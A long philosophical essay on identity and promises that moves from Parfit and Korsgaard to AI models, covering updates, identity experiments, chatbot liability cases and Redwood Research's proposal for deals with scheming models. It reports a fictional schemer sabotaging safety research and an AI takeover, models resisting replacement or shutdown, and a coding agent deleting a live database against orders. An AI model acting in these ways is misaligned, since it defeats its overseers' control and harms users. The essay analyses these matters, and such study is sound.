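Korsgaard compares a person to a state, whereas Parfit compared a person to a nation. A nation may be no more than people with a shared history, but a state exists because people sharing a territory have set up a way of making decisions together. Korsgaard anticipates the reply that groups can act as units too, so the unity of a person is not very deep. She agrees, but thinks this unity can still be a practical necessity.

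Korsgaard discusses the Russian in her later book *Self-Constitution* (2009). In *Book Review. Self-Constitution* (2010), Chappell reports her point that the wife is supposed to hold her husband to giving up the estates by holding herself to her promise. Korsgaard asks, "if she can do this, why can't he?" On Chappell's reading, the young Russian's mistake is to predict his future attitudes as if they were someone else's, when he should ask whether they would be justified. If they would, he should reconsider his plan now, and if not, he should take responsibility for staying a socialist.

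A follower of Parfit can answer that the young man has already asked himself this. He is convinced that socialism is right, but he has seen other young radicals become contented landowners, and a firm decision doesn't remove that evidence. A smoker who sincerely resolves to quit is still wise to get the cigarettes out of the house. The young man's wife may be able to keep to his decision when he can't, because she is less likely to change.

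Hinchman (2010), in *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self*, offers another explanation of why the young man needs help. On his view, forming an intention requires you to expect that you will be able to make sense of what you are doing when you look back on it later. He denies that you must also identify with a principle that you expect will still guide you when you act. He also thinks that following through on an intention means trusting the self who formed it. The young Russian expects his middle-aged self to look back on him as a fool, so he has good reason to doubt that an intention of his own will be enough.

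Korsgaard's argument may also support less unity than she needs. A student starting a three-year degree has to identify with the person who will finish it, but not with herself at 70. Korsgaard could reply that people's plans overlap, so they can never stop identifying with their future. But overlapping plans form another chain, and its two ends may have little in common.

*Commitments of a Divided Self* (Moland 2008) quotes earlier work in which Korsgaard says that people who violate the standards they live by are "for all practical purposes dead or worse than dead". This is close to what the young Russian tells his wife. Korsgaard can distinguish betraying a commitment from giving it up, since she allows that people can shed particular commitments. But Moland objects that her theory can't explain how people adopt commitments or give them up. Without that explanation, it is hard to tell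 whether the landowner has betrayed his principles or legitimately revised them.

If the Russian is one agent throughout his life, it seems he can release his wife from her promise. Korsgaard's comparison of people to states supports this, because a new government can normally forgive a debt its predecessor would have collected. However, her argument is about how people must think of their own futures when they act, so it doesn't show that his wife must treat his latest decision as the one that counts.

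### Promises to oneself

Suppose the young Russian had been single and had promised only himself that he would give the land away. He would be both promisor and promisee, so it seems he could release himself whenever he liked. In 1959 the philosopher Marcus Singer used this point to argue that nobody has duties to themselves. If you owe someone a duty, he said, that person has a right and can give it up, but nobody can release himself from an obligation. He thought people who talk of promising themselves something are only expressing their determination to do it. Thomas Hobbes had argued similarly that laws don't bind a sovereign who can repeal them at will.

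Muñoz replies that being able to free yourself doesn't make you free already. A sovereign is subject to his laws until he repeals them, and a person who has promised herself something is bound until she releases herself. In the logic of obligation, Hobbes's idea becomes the principle ◊◊*p* → ◊*p*, where ◊ means "permissibly". In other words, if you may make an act permissible, it is permissible already. Muñoz gives a counterexample. You may ask your neighbour Carol to lend you her bike, and you may ride it if she agrees, but it doesn't follow that you may ride it without asking.

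This shows that promises to oneself are coherent, but they may still be pointless. Muñoz concedes that a duty you can easily waive gives you no reason to do what it requires. He compares it to a promise to collect a friend from the airport when you know he would happily let you off. You have a duty to collect him, but Muñoz thinks this duty only gives you a reason not to let him down without asking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Connie Rosati suggests that people make promises to themselves to put their authority over themselves at stake, which helps them keep going.

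Schaab, in *Binding Oneself*, argues that duties have to provide reasons, because otherwise nobody could be to blame for ignoring them. In his example, a painter called Francis destroys his masterpiece because his brother ridiculed it, and then blames himself. His self-blame would make little sense if choosing to destroy the painting had released him from his duty not to. Schaab also thinks Muñoz is wrong about the airport case, arguing that the driver's duty ends if he phones and his friend releases him, but not if he just stays at home.

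Schaab adds that releasing yourself may be harder than it looks. He cites Yuliya Kanygina, who thinks it requires reflective endorsement. On this view, a scientist who has carefully weighed the risks of injecting herself with an experimental drug can release herself from a duty not to harm herself, but a medical student who injects it out of bravado can't. Schaab himself suggests that some duties belong to a particular role. If a man owes it to himself as a philosopher to finish a paper, he can't release himself because he wants to play video games, since that desire isn't part of his outlook as a philosopher.

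Kanygina's requirement excludes people who are reckless or weak-willed, but not people whose values have changed. If the Russian thinks carefully at 45 and rejects his old promise to himself, he has met it. Schaab's suggestion gives a less clear result. If only the socialist in him could waive the promise, and he is no longer a socialist, then either nobody can waive it or it disappeared with his socialism. Schaab argues that we should understand duties to oneself as owed to one's present self, which supports the second answer.

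Alternatively, the young man might still hold the claim, as a dead friend might. Schofield argues that people have different perspectives at different times, and that you can owe a duty to yourself at another time because you can't now take up the perspective needed to waive it. Muñoz objects that this would make it wrong to have your wisdom teeth out, because you can't yet consent from the perspective of the groggy patient you will be. Duties to past selves look just as restrictive. Schaab points out that a past self would have had to waive such a duty before there was anyone for it to bind. So a man who swore to himself at 15 that he would never work in an office could still be bound by this at 40, with nobody left to release him.

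Parfit's view makes it especially hard for an earlier self to hold the claim. If the Russian at 45 is too weakly connected to the young man to release himself on the young man's behalf, then the young man could not have bound him either. Treating both effects as matters of degree doesn't help. Let *c* be the share of connections that remain. Under the rule invented for the wife, his obligation has shrunk to *c*, and his attempt to release himself removes the same share of it, leaving *c* × (1 − *c*). This is zero if he hasn't changed at all or has changed completely. It is highest, at a quarter of the original strength, if he has kept exactly half his connections, so promises to oneself would be most binding on people who had half changed, which would be very odd.

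The young Russian therefore had good reason to have his wife make a promise. Because the promise was hers, it could bind her however much he changed, as long as she stayed much the same.

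## Which part of an AI system persists through an update

The young Russian needed a promise from someone who would stay much the same for years. An AI model never gets tired or bored, but its developer can change it overnight. Suppose Lena is learning Portuguese from Wren, an AI tutor that a language school runs on a model it rents from a developer. In March she asks Wren to promise never to translate an exercise for her, even if she begs, and Wren promises. In June, after an update, Lena begs and Wren translates an exercise for her.

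It is debatable whether a language model can promise anything by producing those words. But anyone who thinks Wren broke its promise has to identify what made the promise in March and say whether that thing still existed in June.

### What an update can change

In an update, the developer may have retrained the model, changing its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ferrario, 2025) treats retraining as a form of redesign. Retraining may only adjust a model to new data, but it can also mean switching to a different type of model or redefining the task.

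The school may instead have rewritten Wren's instructions, the text it places before every conversation to tell the model what role to play. This takes minutes and does not change the weights.

A third possibility is that Wren lost its record of the promise. Natangelo (2025) explains in *The Narrative Continuity Test* that a language model keeps nothing between one reply and the next. The software resends the whole conversation each time, and once the text grows too long, the earliest parts drop out, however important they are. What companies call memory is mostly a set of notes that the software stores elsewhere and adds to the model's input. If the school deletes the notes, or the software fails to retrieve the right one, the promise is missing from that input.

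Updates can also add or remove tools, such as a dictionary or access to email. If Wren had promised to email Lena every Monday, losing email access would leave its character unchanged but stop it from keeping the promise.

Finally, the developer may have put a different model behind the same name. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governable Individuals*, point out that suppliers retire and replace models on their own schedules, so a robot's name is no longer evidence about what controls it. They know of no such documented incident in robotics. But they report that the tests they devised did not distinguish two leading models, which suggests that the school might not notice a swap by asking Wren questions. They disclose that they built the systems behind much of their evidence.

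### Candidates for what made the promise

*The Artificial Self* (2026), a paper on how AI models describe themselves, distinguishes several things people might mean by "the AI". These include a single conversation, the weights, the persona (the character the model presents), the whole family of models across versions, and the model together with its memory, tools and social setting. The table shows roughly which of these would survive each kind of update, counting saved transcripts as part of memory.

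| Candidate | Weights retrained | Instructions rewritten | Memory deleted | Tools changed | Another developer's model, same name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The March conversation | As a transcript | As a transcript | No | As a transcript | As a transcript |
| The weights | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The persona | Perhaps | Perhaps | Mostly | Yes | Perhaps |
| The model family | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
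| The model with its memory and tools | In part | In part | In part | In part | In part |

None of the candidates fits Wren's promise to Lena very well. If the March conversation made the promise, it no longer existed by the time Lena begged for anything, so nothing was left to keep the promise or break it. The weights lasted longer, but they also produced replies to thousands of other learners, to whom Wren had promised nothing. A conversation doesn't alter the weights, so they would contain no trace of the promise even if the developer never retrained them.

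The model family persists through most updates, but only because it is so broad. It may include a small model that has never run Wren and a successor that nobody has built yet. Lena probably had the persona in mind, because she was talking to Wren and had never heard of the developer. But a persona is a character, and several models could present the same character at once.

Of the candidates that last, only the model with its memory and tools might contain anything about this particular promise, such as a note saying "Promised Lena no translations." Marta's convictions and her memory of promising Tom were in the same head. Wren's weights and instructions supply something like values, while the note records the promise, and the school can keep either without the other. A retrained Wren could have the note but no inclination to refuse Lena translations. Without the note, an unchanged Wren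 could be as strict as ever with learners who ask it to be, but it would have no record that Lena had asked.

### What an AI model's promise could mean

Two people who make a deal know roughly what they are committing to. Each expects the other to be around later, and to face legal or social consequences if they break the deal. But engineers can pause an AI model, copy it, or return it to an earlier state. *The Artificial Self* asks what a model's promise could mean without that shared understanding, and how anyone could hold the model accountable for breaking it.

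Users can do some of this too, because many chat services let them edit an earlier message. If Lena returns to the point just before the promise, she will still remember it, but it won't be in the conversation Wren reads. She can then get her translation without asking Wren to release her or persuading it to break its word. The paper describes a similar problem when someone tries to manipulate a model. The user can learn from a firm refusal what to avoid, then try again from an earlier point, where the model has no record of the first attempt.

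Some of these problems result from product design. The school could prevent rollbacks and give Wren one continuous memory of each learner. In principle, lawmakers could require each AI system to run on a single robot and forbid anyone to copy it. *The Artificial Self* warns that such limits would have drawbacks, because many plans for detecting dangerous models rely on testing them in simulated environments, and copying lets one model do many jobs at once. The differences could also help the promisee. If researchers learn to read a model's internal workings more reliably, they may be able to check whether it intends to keep its word, which Tom could never do with Marta.

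What a model considers itself to be may also affect how it behaves. In some experiments, models have behaved with hostility after learning that a successor would replace their weights. A model that identified with its whole family of models might treat replacement more like growing older. Researchers report that telling a model to draw the boundary of its identity differently can change its behaviour as much as giving it a different goal.

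### Telling models where their identity lies

If models can adopt different boundaries, it matters whether they stick to one. *The Artificial Self* reports an experiment in which each model's instructions were one of seven descriptions of what an AI model is. One located the model's identity in its weights and another in its character. The other five were controls: a paraphrase of the weights description, a self-contradictory version of it, a list of rules, membership of a research project, and a professional role. The researchers told the model that they might switch its identity and asked it to rate each alternative from −2 (strongly negative) to +2 (strongly positive). They tested 15 models from six developers and repeated each test ten times with the options in a different order.

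The weights description averaged +0.59 and the character description +0.58. The paraphrase also scored +0.58, so the models responded to meaning more than wording. The professional role was close to neutral at −0.02, while the research project scored −0.81, the rules −0.96 and the contradictory description −1.72.

A second experiment gave 13 of these models either one of six boundaries or a single line that stated their name and called them an AI assistant. The six boundaries were the five in the table above and the collection of all copies running at the same time. Models given a boundary rated it between 4.49 and 4.96 out of 5 on average and made it their first choice in 75 to 96 per cent of trials. Models given only the single line preferred to switch 84 per cent of the time, and 11 of the 13 rated character highest.

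Beyond that, the models differed a good deal. Starting from the single line, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the model family 4.4 and the weights 2.6. GPT-5.2 was unusually favourable to the single conversation. When the researchers told it that it was the collection of all its running copies, it never chose to keep that identity. Claude Opus 3 and Opus 4 rated the model family notably higher than later Claude models did. The researchers suggest that training may have changed, or that the newer models' training data may include more about how Claude versions differ.

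This last result makes it hard to settle the matter by asking the model. A model's answer in March might be that it is the whole family, and its successor's answer in June might be that it is only the present conversation. The update would then have changed the answer about whether anything survived it. The school's instructions could change the answer too. Across the models, the identity the researchers assigned accounted for 15 to 55 per cent of the variation in ratings.

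A model's attachment to a description also does not show that the description is true. *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable* extends these experiments and finds that models can prefer to keep a contradictory identity even when they could switch to a coherent one. The effect was weaker but still present in more capable models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Developers also train models to talk about themselves in particular ways, so some of the ratings may reflect company policy.

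### Three tests of sameness

Ferrario's 2025 paper offers a test of whether an AI system is the same system at two different times, without relying on the model's descriptions of itself. The test uses the system's function, such as predicting credit risk from financial data, and its trustworthiness profile, a list of commitments it must meet to work properly, such as keeping accuracy above 90 per cent. It also uses a number, τ(*t*), that measures how well the system is meeting those commitments at time *t*. The system is the same at *t*₁ and *t*₂ if and only if it has the same function and profile at both times and τ(*t*₁) = τ(*t*₂).

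In Ferrario's simplest example, accuracy is the only commitment. The level is 1 if accuracy is at least 90 per cent, 0.5 if it is between 70 and 90, and 0 below that. A system whose accuracy falls from 95 to 91 per cent therefore persists, but one that falls to 89 per cent doesn't. In another example, a fitness app becomes biased, and engineers restore its original level by replacing its model. Ferrario counts the repaired app as a new one because his criterion also assumes an unbroken path between the two times being compared. He compares it to a watch that someone has taken apart and reassembled, which he also counts as a different watch. As written, however, the formula compares only the two end points, so the repaired app should be the original.

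The same test can compare two systems that exist at the same time. Two parcel-sorting machines in a warehouse might run on different models, but if their functions, profiles and levels match, Ferrario calls them identical as sorting robots. Like Parfit's billiard balls, they are qualitatively identical but still two separate things, and if one machine crushes a parcel, the other didn't do it. So a manager could use the test to check whether one machine can replace the other, but it doesn't identify which system made Lena a promise.

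The European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, treats a high-risk system as new after a "substantial modification" and requires a new assessment. A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose.

Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, shows why this rule is hard to apply, using the example of a system that sorts emergency patients into low and high priority. A respiratory outbreak hits older people hardest, and the new patients no longer resemble those in the developers' data. For about a month, the provider retrains the model overnight. It also adds constraints to reduce unfairness between age groups, and explanations of what would have changed a patient's priority. Meanwhile,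 the hospital's engineers make other changes that the provider doesn't oversee. A review later finds that the explanations have become useless for talking to patients' families. The provider points to stable accuracy and insists that the system is the same, but many clinicians want a full reassessment.

By Ferrario's test, the system probably did not persist, because the new constraints and explanations altered its trustworthiness profile. The Act may well give the same result, but only if the changes were unplanned and affected the system's compliance or purpose. Changes that the provider planned and assessed beforehand leave the system the same in law. Whether a system persists can therefore depend on what a company wrote down before selling it, which has no parallel in Marta's life. The Act also has no general test for whether two copies that exist at the same time are the same system.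 The provider has sold licences to twelve institutions, and it is unclear whether a fault at one counts against the copies at the others.

Natangelo's Narrative Continuity Test assesses whether someone using an AI system is still dealing with the same interlocutor. A system passes only if it remembers what matters, keeps its goals, corrects its own mistakes, maintains a stable style and set of positions, and stays in its role. The condition most relevant to promises is the one about goals, which requires a system to keep a declared objective across sessions until it has achieved the objective or openly revised it. Wren fails this condition because it translated for Lena without mentioning that it had promised not to.

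Natangelo thinks that current models fail all five conditions because they have no lasting internal state, and that making them larger won't help. His test is a conceptual proposal without thresholds or measurements, so he bases this claim on how models work and supports it with examples. One example shows that a commitment can lapse without any update. In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database, although the customer had told it eleven times, in capitals, not to make such changes.

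The three tests can disagree about Wren. If the developer retrained the model to be more obliging but kept its purpose, accuracy and documented standards the same, Wren would be the same system under the first test. It would also be the same under the Act's rule, if that rule applied to language tutors. Under the Narrative Continuity Test, Lena would be dealing with a different interlocutor. That answer is the most relevant to whether she should rely on Wren, but it doesn't explain well who made the promise. People often break promises without becoming someone else, but if failing to keep a commitment made a system a different interlocutor, no system could ever break its own promise.

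Qin and colleagues avoid this by basing identity on a written commitment instead of behaviour. They propose giving each robot a public record of what it is for, what it may not do, which bodies it may occupy and who may update it. Software outside the model would block any action the record didn't allow. The robot could then learn without limit and remain the same individual even if all its weights changed, but the operator would have to sign any expansion of its powers. If the school added "no translations for Lena" to such a record, the ban would apply to whatever model ran Wren. But the school could also sign a change that removed the ban, and Tom would not have valued Marta's promise much if her employer could have cancelled it in the same way.

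### Counting AI agents

All these tests assume that we know which system we are asking about. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, describe a case where we don't. In 2030, you let an AI agent improve your home internet connection. It makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheap agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later, two FBI agents tell you that your home has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The cheap agents no longer exist. One of the AIs identified itself by a build number that nobody now recognises. It is unclear whether the original agent and its copies were eighteen actors or one, and whether the cheap agents were actors at all.

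Arbel and colleagues distinguish thin identity, which connects each action of an AI to a human in charge of it, from thick identity, which divides the AIs themselves into lasting units with stable, coherent goals. They think the law needs thick identity because people will supervise AI agents less and less closely, and a penalty can deter only if it falls on the agent whose goals led to the harm. They say this reasoning is practical and doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious.

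Their solution is a new kind of company, the "Algorithmic Corporation" or A-corp, which humans own and AIs run. It could own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. An action would count as the A-corp's only if it carried the company's secure digital certificate, which would link it to the human owners. Thick identity is supposed to develop by itself. The A-corp would hold the money and computing power that its AI managers need to achieve their goals, so they would have a strong reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals. A-corps whose managers chose badly would waste their resources and fail, so the survivors would tend to behave like single agents.

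An A-corp could outlast every model inside it, as a bank outlasts its staff. If an A-corp ran Wren, Lena could name it as the party she had dealt with in both March and June. This resembles Korsgaard's comparison of a person to a state. But A-corps don't exist yet, so the claim that they would develop coherent goals is a prediction. And if a new model with different goals took over the certificate, the A-corp would still be the same legal entity but not the stable, goal-directed unit that thick identity requires, and the question about Marta's changed values would apply to it too.

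### How far connectedness carries over

Psychological connectedness seems well suited to AI models because it comes in degrees and doesn't require a particular body. A model retrained on slightly different data may keep nearly all its dispositions, and one can call it strongly connected to its predecessor without deciding whether the two are numerically the same. To adapt the earlier made-up figures, suppose each version keeps 80 per cent of the connections and the developer releases a new one every three months. After a year, about 41 per cent (0.8⁴) would remain, a degree of change that took Marta 25 years.

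Psychological continuity depends more on the size of each step than on the pace of change. Marta changed so gradually that her continuity was never in doubt, but an update happens all at once. An update that kept only 30 per cent of a model's psychological connections would fall short of the half that Parfit counts as enough for strong connectedness. Continuity could then fail too, which never happens when people change their minds in the ordinary way.

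Khoury's requirement that connections be causal would rule out a rival developer's model that happened to behave like the old Wren. But models can influence each other through text. After ChatGPT became popular, other companies' models sometimes claimed to be ChatGPT, probably because they had learned from text about it or by it. An account of connectedness for AI models would have to specify whether a trait picked up this way connects one model to the other, which Parfit's examples don't settle.

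Copies cause a different problem. When Wren made its promise, the same weights may have been running ten thousand other conversations. The copies in those conversations shared the character behind the promise but had no record of it, unlike Parfit's Lefty and Righty, who both remember the crime. If character counts, connectedness links the promise to every copy equally, and if memory counts, it may link the promise to no copy once the conversation ends. We rarely have to choose between them in human cases, because memory and character usually stay in the same person.

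People also have some part in how their values change. Marta's changed as she worked, read and grew older, and no one else decided what she would come to believe. A developer decides what a retrained model should be like, which puts Wren closer to Dora, the thief whose doctors changed her values. On Parfit's strictest psychological criterion, even a small change would break Wren's continuity if retraining counts as tampering, but Wren could survive a very large one if retraining counts as the normal way for a model to develop. It is hard to say which is right, since a model has no other way to develop. But the school may want a change for its own reasons. If learners cancel their subscriptions because Wren refuses to translate, the school can ask for a more obliging tutor, and Wren's promise to Lena would not prevent it.

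## Who answers for an earlier AI model's promises and acts

Lena can complain to the language school without first deciding whether Wren survived the update, because the school offered her the tutor in March and was still charging her for it in June. A Canadian tribunal has rejected an airline's argument that it was not responsible for what its software told a customer.

### An airline and its chatbot

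Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply also linked to a page where the airline ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid full fare both ways, applied for the reduction within a week, and spent months trying to get it. In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

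In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He said the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it, since customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another. He ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

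Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of software the chatbot was, and Rivers didn't need it to decide the claim. The chatbot gave the misleading reply in November 2022, and Moffatt relied on it that month. If the airline had replaced the chatbot the next morning, Moffatt's claim would have been just as strong.

However, the claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone misleading information, not for breaking a promise. Rivers therefore used the reliance measure of damages, which here came to the difference between the full and reduced fares, the same sum that expectation damages would have given. But if a chatbot offers a customer a free flight to Paris and she spends nothing in reliance on the offer, she has no loss to recover under this kind of claim. To get the flight or its value, she would have to show that the airline had committed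 itself.

### When a model's promise commits a company

A Chinese court considered a promise of this kind in 2025. A man named Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about university admissions, and it gave him false information about a campus. When he challenged this, its replies still presented the information as correct. It also generated a promise of 100,000 yuan (about £10,000) in compensation if the information was wrong, and a suggestion that he take the matter to the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

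The court dismissed the claim in December 2025. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) summarises its reasons. An AI system isn't a legal person under Chinese law, so it can't make a binding declaration by itself. The court couldn't attribute the promise to the developer either, because nothing showed that the developer had used the chatbot to convey an intention to pay compensation. Sixth Tone reports that the developer hadn't authorised the system to speak for it in this way. The court also thought Liang couldn't reasonably rely on such a statement, because these systems are so unpredictable. The developer had displayed prominent warnings that the chatbot's answers might be wrong.

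The facts of the two cases help reconcile the rulings. Air Canada put its chatbot on its website to answer questions about its own fares, so a customer would naturally take the answers as the airline's. The chatbot Liang used answered questions about anything, and he had already caught it in an error when he decided to take its offer of compensation seriously. Air Canada might also have done better with a contractual defence if it had given the tribunal the terms it was relying on.

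British guidance is close to the Canadian ruling. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's consumer and competition regulator, warns businesses that they are responsible if an AI agent they use does something illegal. It compares this to their responsibility for an employee, and says it holds even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The CMA adds that a business that breaks consumer law could be fined up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover and might have to compensate its customers.

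The comparison with an employee also helps explain who is responsible after a model is updated. When a sales assistant resigns, the shop still has to honour the orders she took, whether or not her replacement shares her outlook. If Wren had agreed in March to charge Lena £10 a month for a year, and the school had set it up to agree prices, the school couldn't raise her price in June just because it had a new model.

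Legislators had dealt with part of this problem before language models existed. Ohio's statute allows two companies' electronic agents to form a contract even if no human knew of it or reviewed the terms (reproduced by Trellis, a legal database). UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), drafted by the United Nations' commission on trade law, is a template that countries can adopt. It has separate articles on attributing a system's actions and on unexpected actions. Its definition of an automated system includes non-deterministic systems, so the template can cover software that doesn't always give the same answer to the same question. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms for contracts between businesses, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, which the European Law Institute has not yet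 approved.

None of this is likely to help Lena with Wren's actual promise about translations. She paid nothing extra for it and lost little when Wren broke it. Still, the school invited her to treat Wren as her tutor, and a decent school would pass on a human tutor's arrangements when that tutor left. The school should have either kept the arrangement or warned learners that the update might end it.

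### When an earlier model does harm

Suppose Nadia, another learner, is allergic to cashews. In March she asks Wren what *castanha* means on a Brazilian snack packet, and Wren answers "chestnut". The word can mean that, but in Brazil it often refers to cashews. Nadia eats the snack, spends two nights in hospital and loses a week's wages. By June the updated Wren gives the right answer.

The improvement in Wren's Portuguese does not reduce what the school owes Nadia. If the school was careless, she may have a claim to her lost wages, and the update does not compensate her for them. The update does reduce the danger to other learners, but that is a separate task. If the June model still translated the word as "chestnut", the school would need to correct it even if that model had never hurt anyone.

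The Replit case shows the same division. After the coding agent deleted a customer's live database, it wrote a contrite message calling this a catastrophic failure on its part. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, then answered publicly for the company. He called the deletion unacceptable, offered the customer a refund, and said Replit was separating customers' test databases from their live ones. The separation protected other customers by limiting what the agent could reach, so it would have been useful even if Replit never changed the model.

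Blaming the updated model seems to add nothing. On the connectedness account, blame for a past act fits only a moral agent who still has the flaw behind it. An updated model may well have the old flaw, and testers can find out by asking it the same question a thousand times. But they can record the flaw without resenting the model, and few people think current models are moral agents. If they aren't, blame fits neither the updated model nor the old one.

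On Schlick's view, we should blame whoever would gain a useful motive from it. Scolding Wren may change how it behaves for the rest of that conversation, but it won't affect the next one unless the developer trains on the transcript. Fining the school and the developer gives them a reason to test the next version properly. Unless lawmakers create something like the AI-run companies proposed in *How to Count AIs*, a model has no money to lose and no say in how its developer retrains it.

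An apology from the model is also weak evidence that anything has changed. Marta couldn't have apologised sincerely before she reformed, but Replit's agent produced its apology before anyone had fixed anything. A model trained to be polite will usually apologise whether or not it is about to repeat the mistake.

People at the companies can deserve blame in the ordinary way. If the school's managers knew that Wren made dangerous errors about food and offered it anyway, they remain to blame after the model is retired. A company that says it has withdrawn the faulty version may be telling the truth about correction but avoiding the subject of repair. Deleting that version may also make it harder to discover what went wrong.

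### What a deal with a scheming model would involve

In all these cases, a company could answer for the model. A model might also make agreements on its own behalf with the company that built it. Redwood Research is an organisation that studies how to use AI models safely when they may be untrustworthy. Its *Making deals with early schemers* proposes such agreements with misaligned models, meaning models with goals their developers did not intend. Schemers are misaligned models that strategically hide their goals and work against their developers.

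The proposal starts with a fictional company in March 2028, where a model called CoCo-Q does most of the research. CoCo-Q would like to take power but knows it would fail, so it usually does what people ask and occasionally sabotages safety research. That December the company deploys a more capable successor, CoCo-R, which is also misaligned, and this leads to an AI takeover. CoCo-Q may gain nothing from the takeover, because CoCo-R could have quite different goals and no reason to reward it. CoCo-Q also has little chance of secretly training CoCo-R to share its goals, since the company itself failed to train CoCo-Q as it wished. Like the young Russian, CoCo-Q has to expect that its successor will not care about the same things.

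Redwood Research thinks people could offer such a model a better deal. CoCo-Q would reveal that it is misaligned and show how, for example by demonstrating that it can reason without its overseers noticing. It would stop sabotaging research, point out security holes, explain any signals that its copies use to collude, and not try to take over the company. In return, the company would give a foundation money earmarked for CoCo-Q's interests. CoCo-Q and the foundation's trustees would decide how to spend it, as long as they did nothing harmful. They might give it to a cause CoCo-Q favours or buy computing time for CoCo-Q to reflect on its values.

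Both sides could gain from a deal, as some made-up figures show. Suppose that without one, people have a 69 per cent chance of staying in control, CoCo-R has a 30 per cent chance of taking over and CoCo-Q has a 1 per cent chance. With CoCo-Q's help, people's chance rises to 90 per cent, CoCo-R's falls to 10 and CoCo-Q gives up its own. If CoCo-Q cares only about its expected share of the world's resources and trusts people completely, it should accept any share above 1.1 per cent (0.01 ÷ 0.9). If it thinks there is only a one in four chance that people will keep their promise, it needs more than 4.4 per cent. Even then, people's expected share would be about 86 per cent, compared with 69 without a deal. Distrust therefore means people must offer more, but it doesn't necessarily prevent a deal. There is a limit to how much more they can offer, because too generous an offer may look like a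 trick.

CoCo-Q could receive part of the payment once the company had partly confirmed that the model was cooperating. Redwood Research expects most of the money to stay invested in escrow until people can properly judge CoCo-Q's conduct, which might not be possible until society has come safely through the arrival of much more capable AI. By then, trustworthy models and better tools for reading a model's internal workings might show whether CoCo-Q had secretly kept sabotaging its work.

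CoCo-Q would therefore probably have successors long before most of its payment was due, and it might have been out of service for years by the due date. The foundation would have to make sure that someone had kept CoCo-Q's weights, important conversations and records of what it did. The foundation could then pay CoCo-Q by running it again or by spending money on something the model had chosen earlier. A model that wanted its reward immediately would find these terms unattractive.

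### What could stop such a deal

Redwood Research borrows its account of the obstacles from James Fearon, a political scientist who asked in 1995 why rational states fight wars that leave both worse off than a settlement would. One reason he gave is that each side has private information and a motive to misrepresent it. CoCo-Q can't discuss what it would receive for revealing that it is misaligned without hinting to the company that it is. By default, it will also forget the negotiation, which the people will remember.

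Fearon's other main reason is that neither side can be sure the other will keep its word. CoCo-Q can't sue anybody, because AI models aren't legal persons, so the proposal relies on a foundation whose trustees could make contracts on the AI's behalf. Redwood Research admits that the legal system isn't set up for this, and that it might be hard to bind trustees to represent a misaligned AI. A company also can't promise what it doesn't control. It can hand over its own money today, but it can't guarantee that a government will leave the foundation's money alone in 2040.

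The company also has trouble trusting CoCo-Q. CoCo-Q may agree to a deal in one conversation and behave as before in others, because it doesn't know about the agreement or has no stable goals across contexts. A well-behaved model that had never sabotaged anything might also claim to be a schemer and accept a deal. Redwood Research would generally pay only if the model had really been a schemer and could help. People can check some of what they are buying, such as a security hole, as soon as CoCo-Q points it out, but they can't as easily check that it has put its best effort into a year of safety research.

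Developers habitually test models on invented situations, and a model that has seen hundreds of them has good reason to suspect that an offer of money is another test. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* suggests that developers never deceive models about deals. They could also choose an "honesty string", a fixed piece of text that they include only when everything they are telling the model is true, and block outsiders from using it. The paper also suggests compensating models that harmed their own interests by helping people, especially if they did so because someone had deceived them. Developers would have to save enough data to work out later what they owed.

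The situations in which Redwood Research wants developers to be honest include telling a model that one of its copies has already made a deal. It suggests asking the model to keep the deal "since you are that AI's copy, and share its goals". This may be persuasive while the goals are the same, because the payment will further the goals of every copy. It is much less persuasive after an update that changes the goals, because the updated model would be asked to work for a reward that its predecessor wanted, and could reasonably ask why it should. Palmer's objection to Parfit applies here, since the company would have bought a promise that lasts only until the next retraining, although it would have little reason to complain if it did the retraining itself.

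### What Anthropic has promised about retired models

A developer can make promises about its models without waiting for one to scheme. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did so in November 2025 in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*. It promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before withdrawing it and to record any preferences the model expressed about how the company should develop and use later models, but it did not promise to act on those preferences.

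Anthropic had several reasons for keeping the weights of older models. Some users are attached to particular models, and researchers want to study old ones. The company also thinks that models might have morally relevant preferences, though it calls this the most speculative reason. And in fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being taken offline, especially if its replacement did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when it had no ethical options, it sometimes behaved in ways that worried the company. Telling a model that its weights will be kept may give it less reason to resist.

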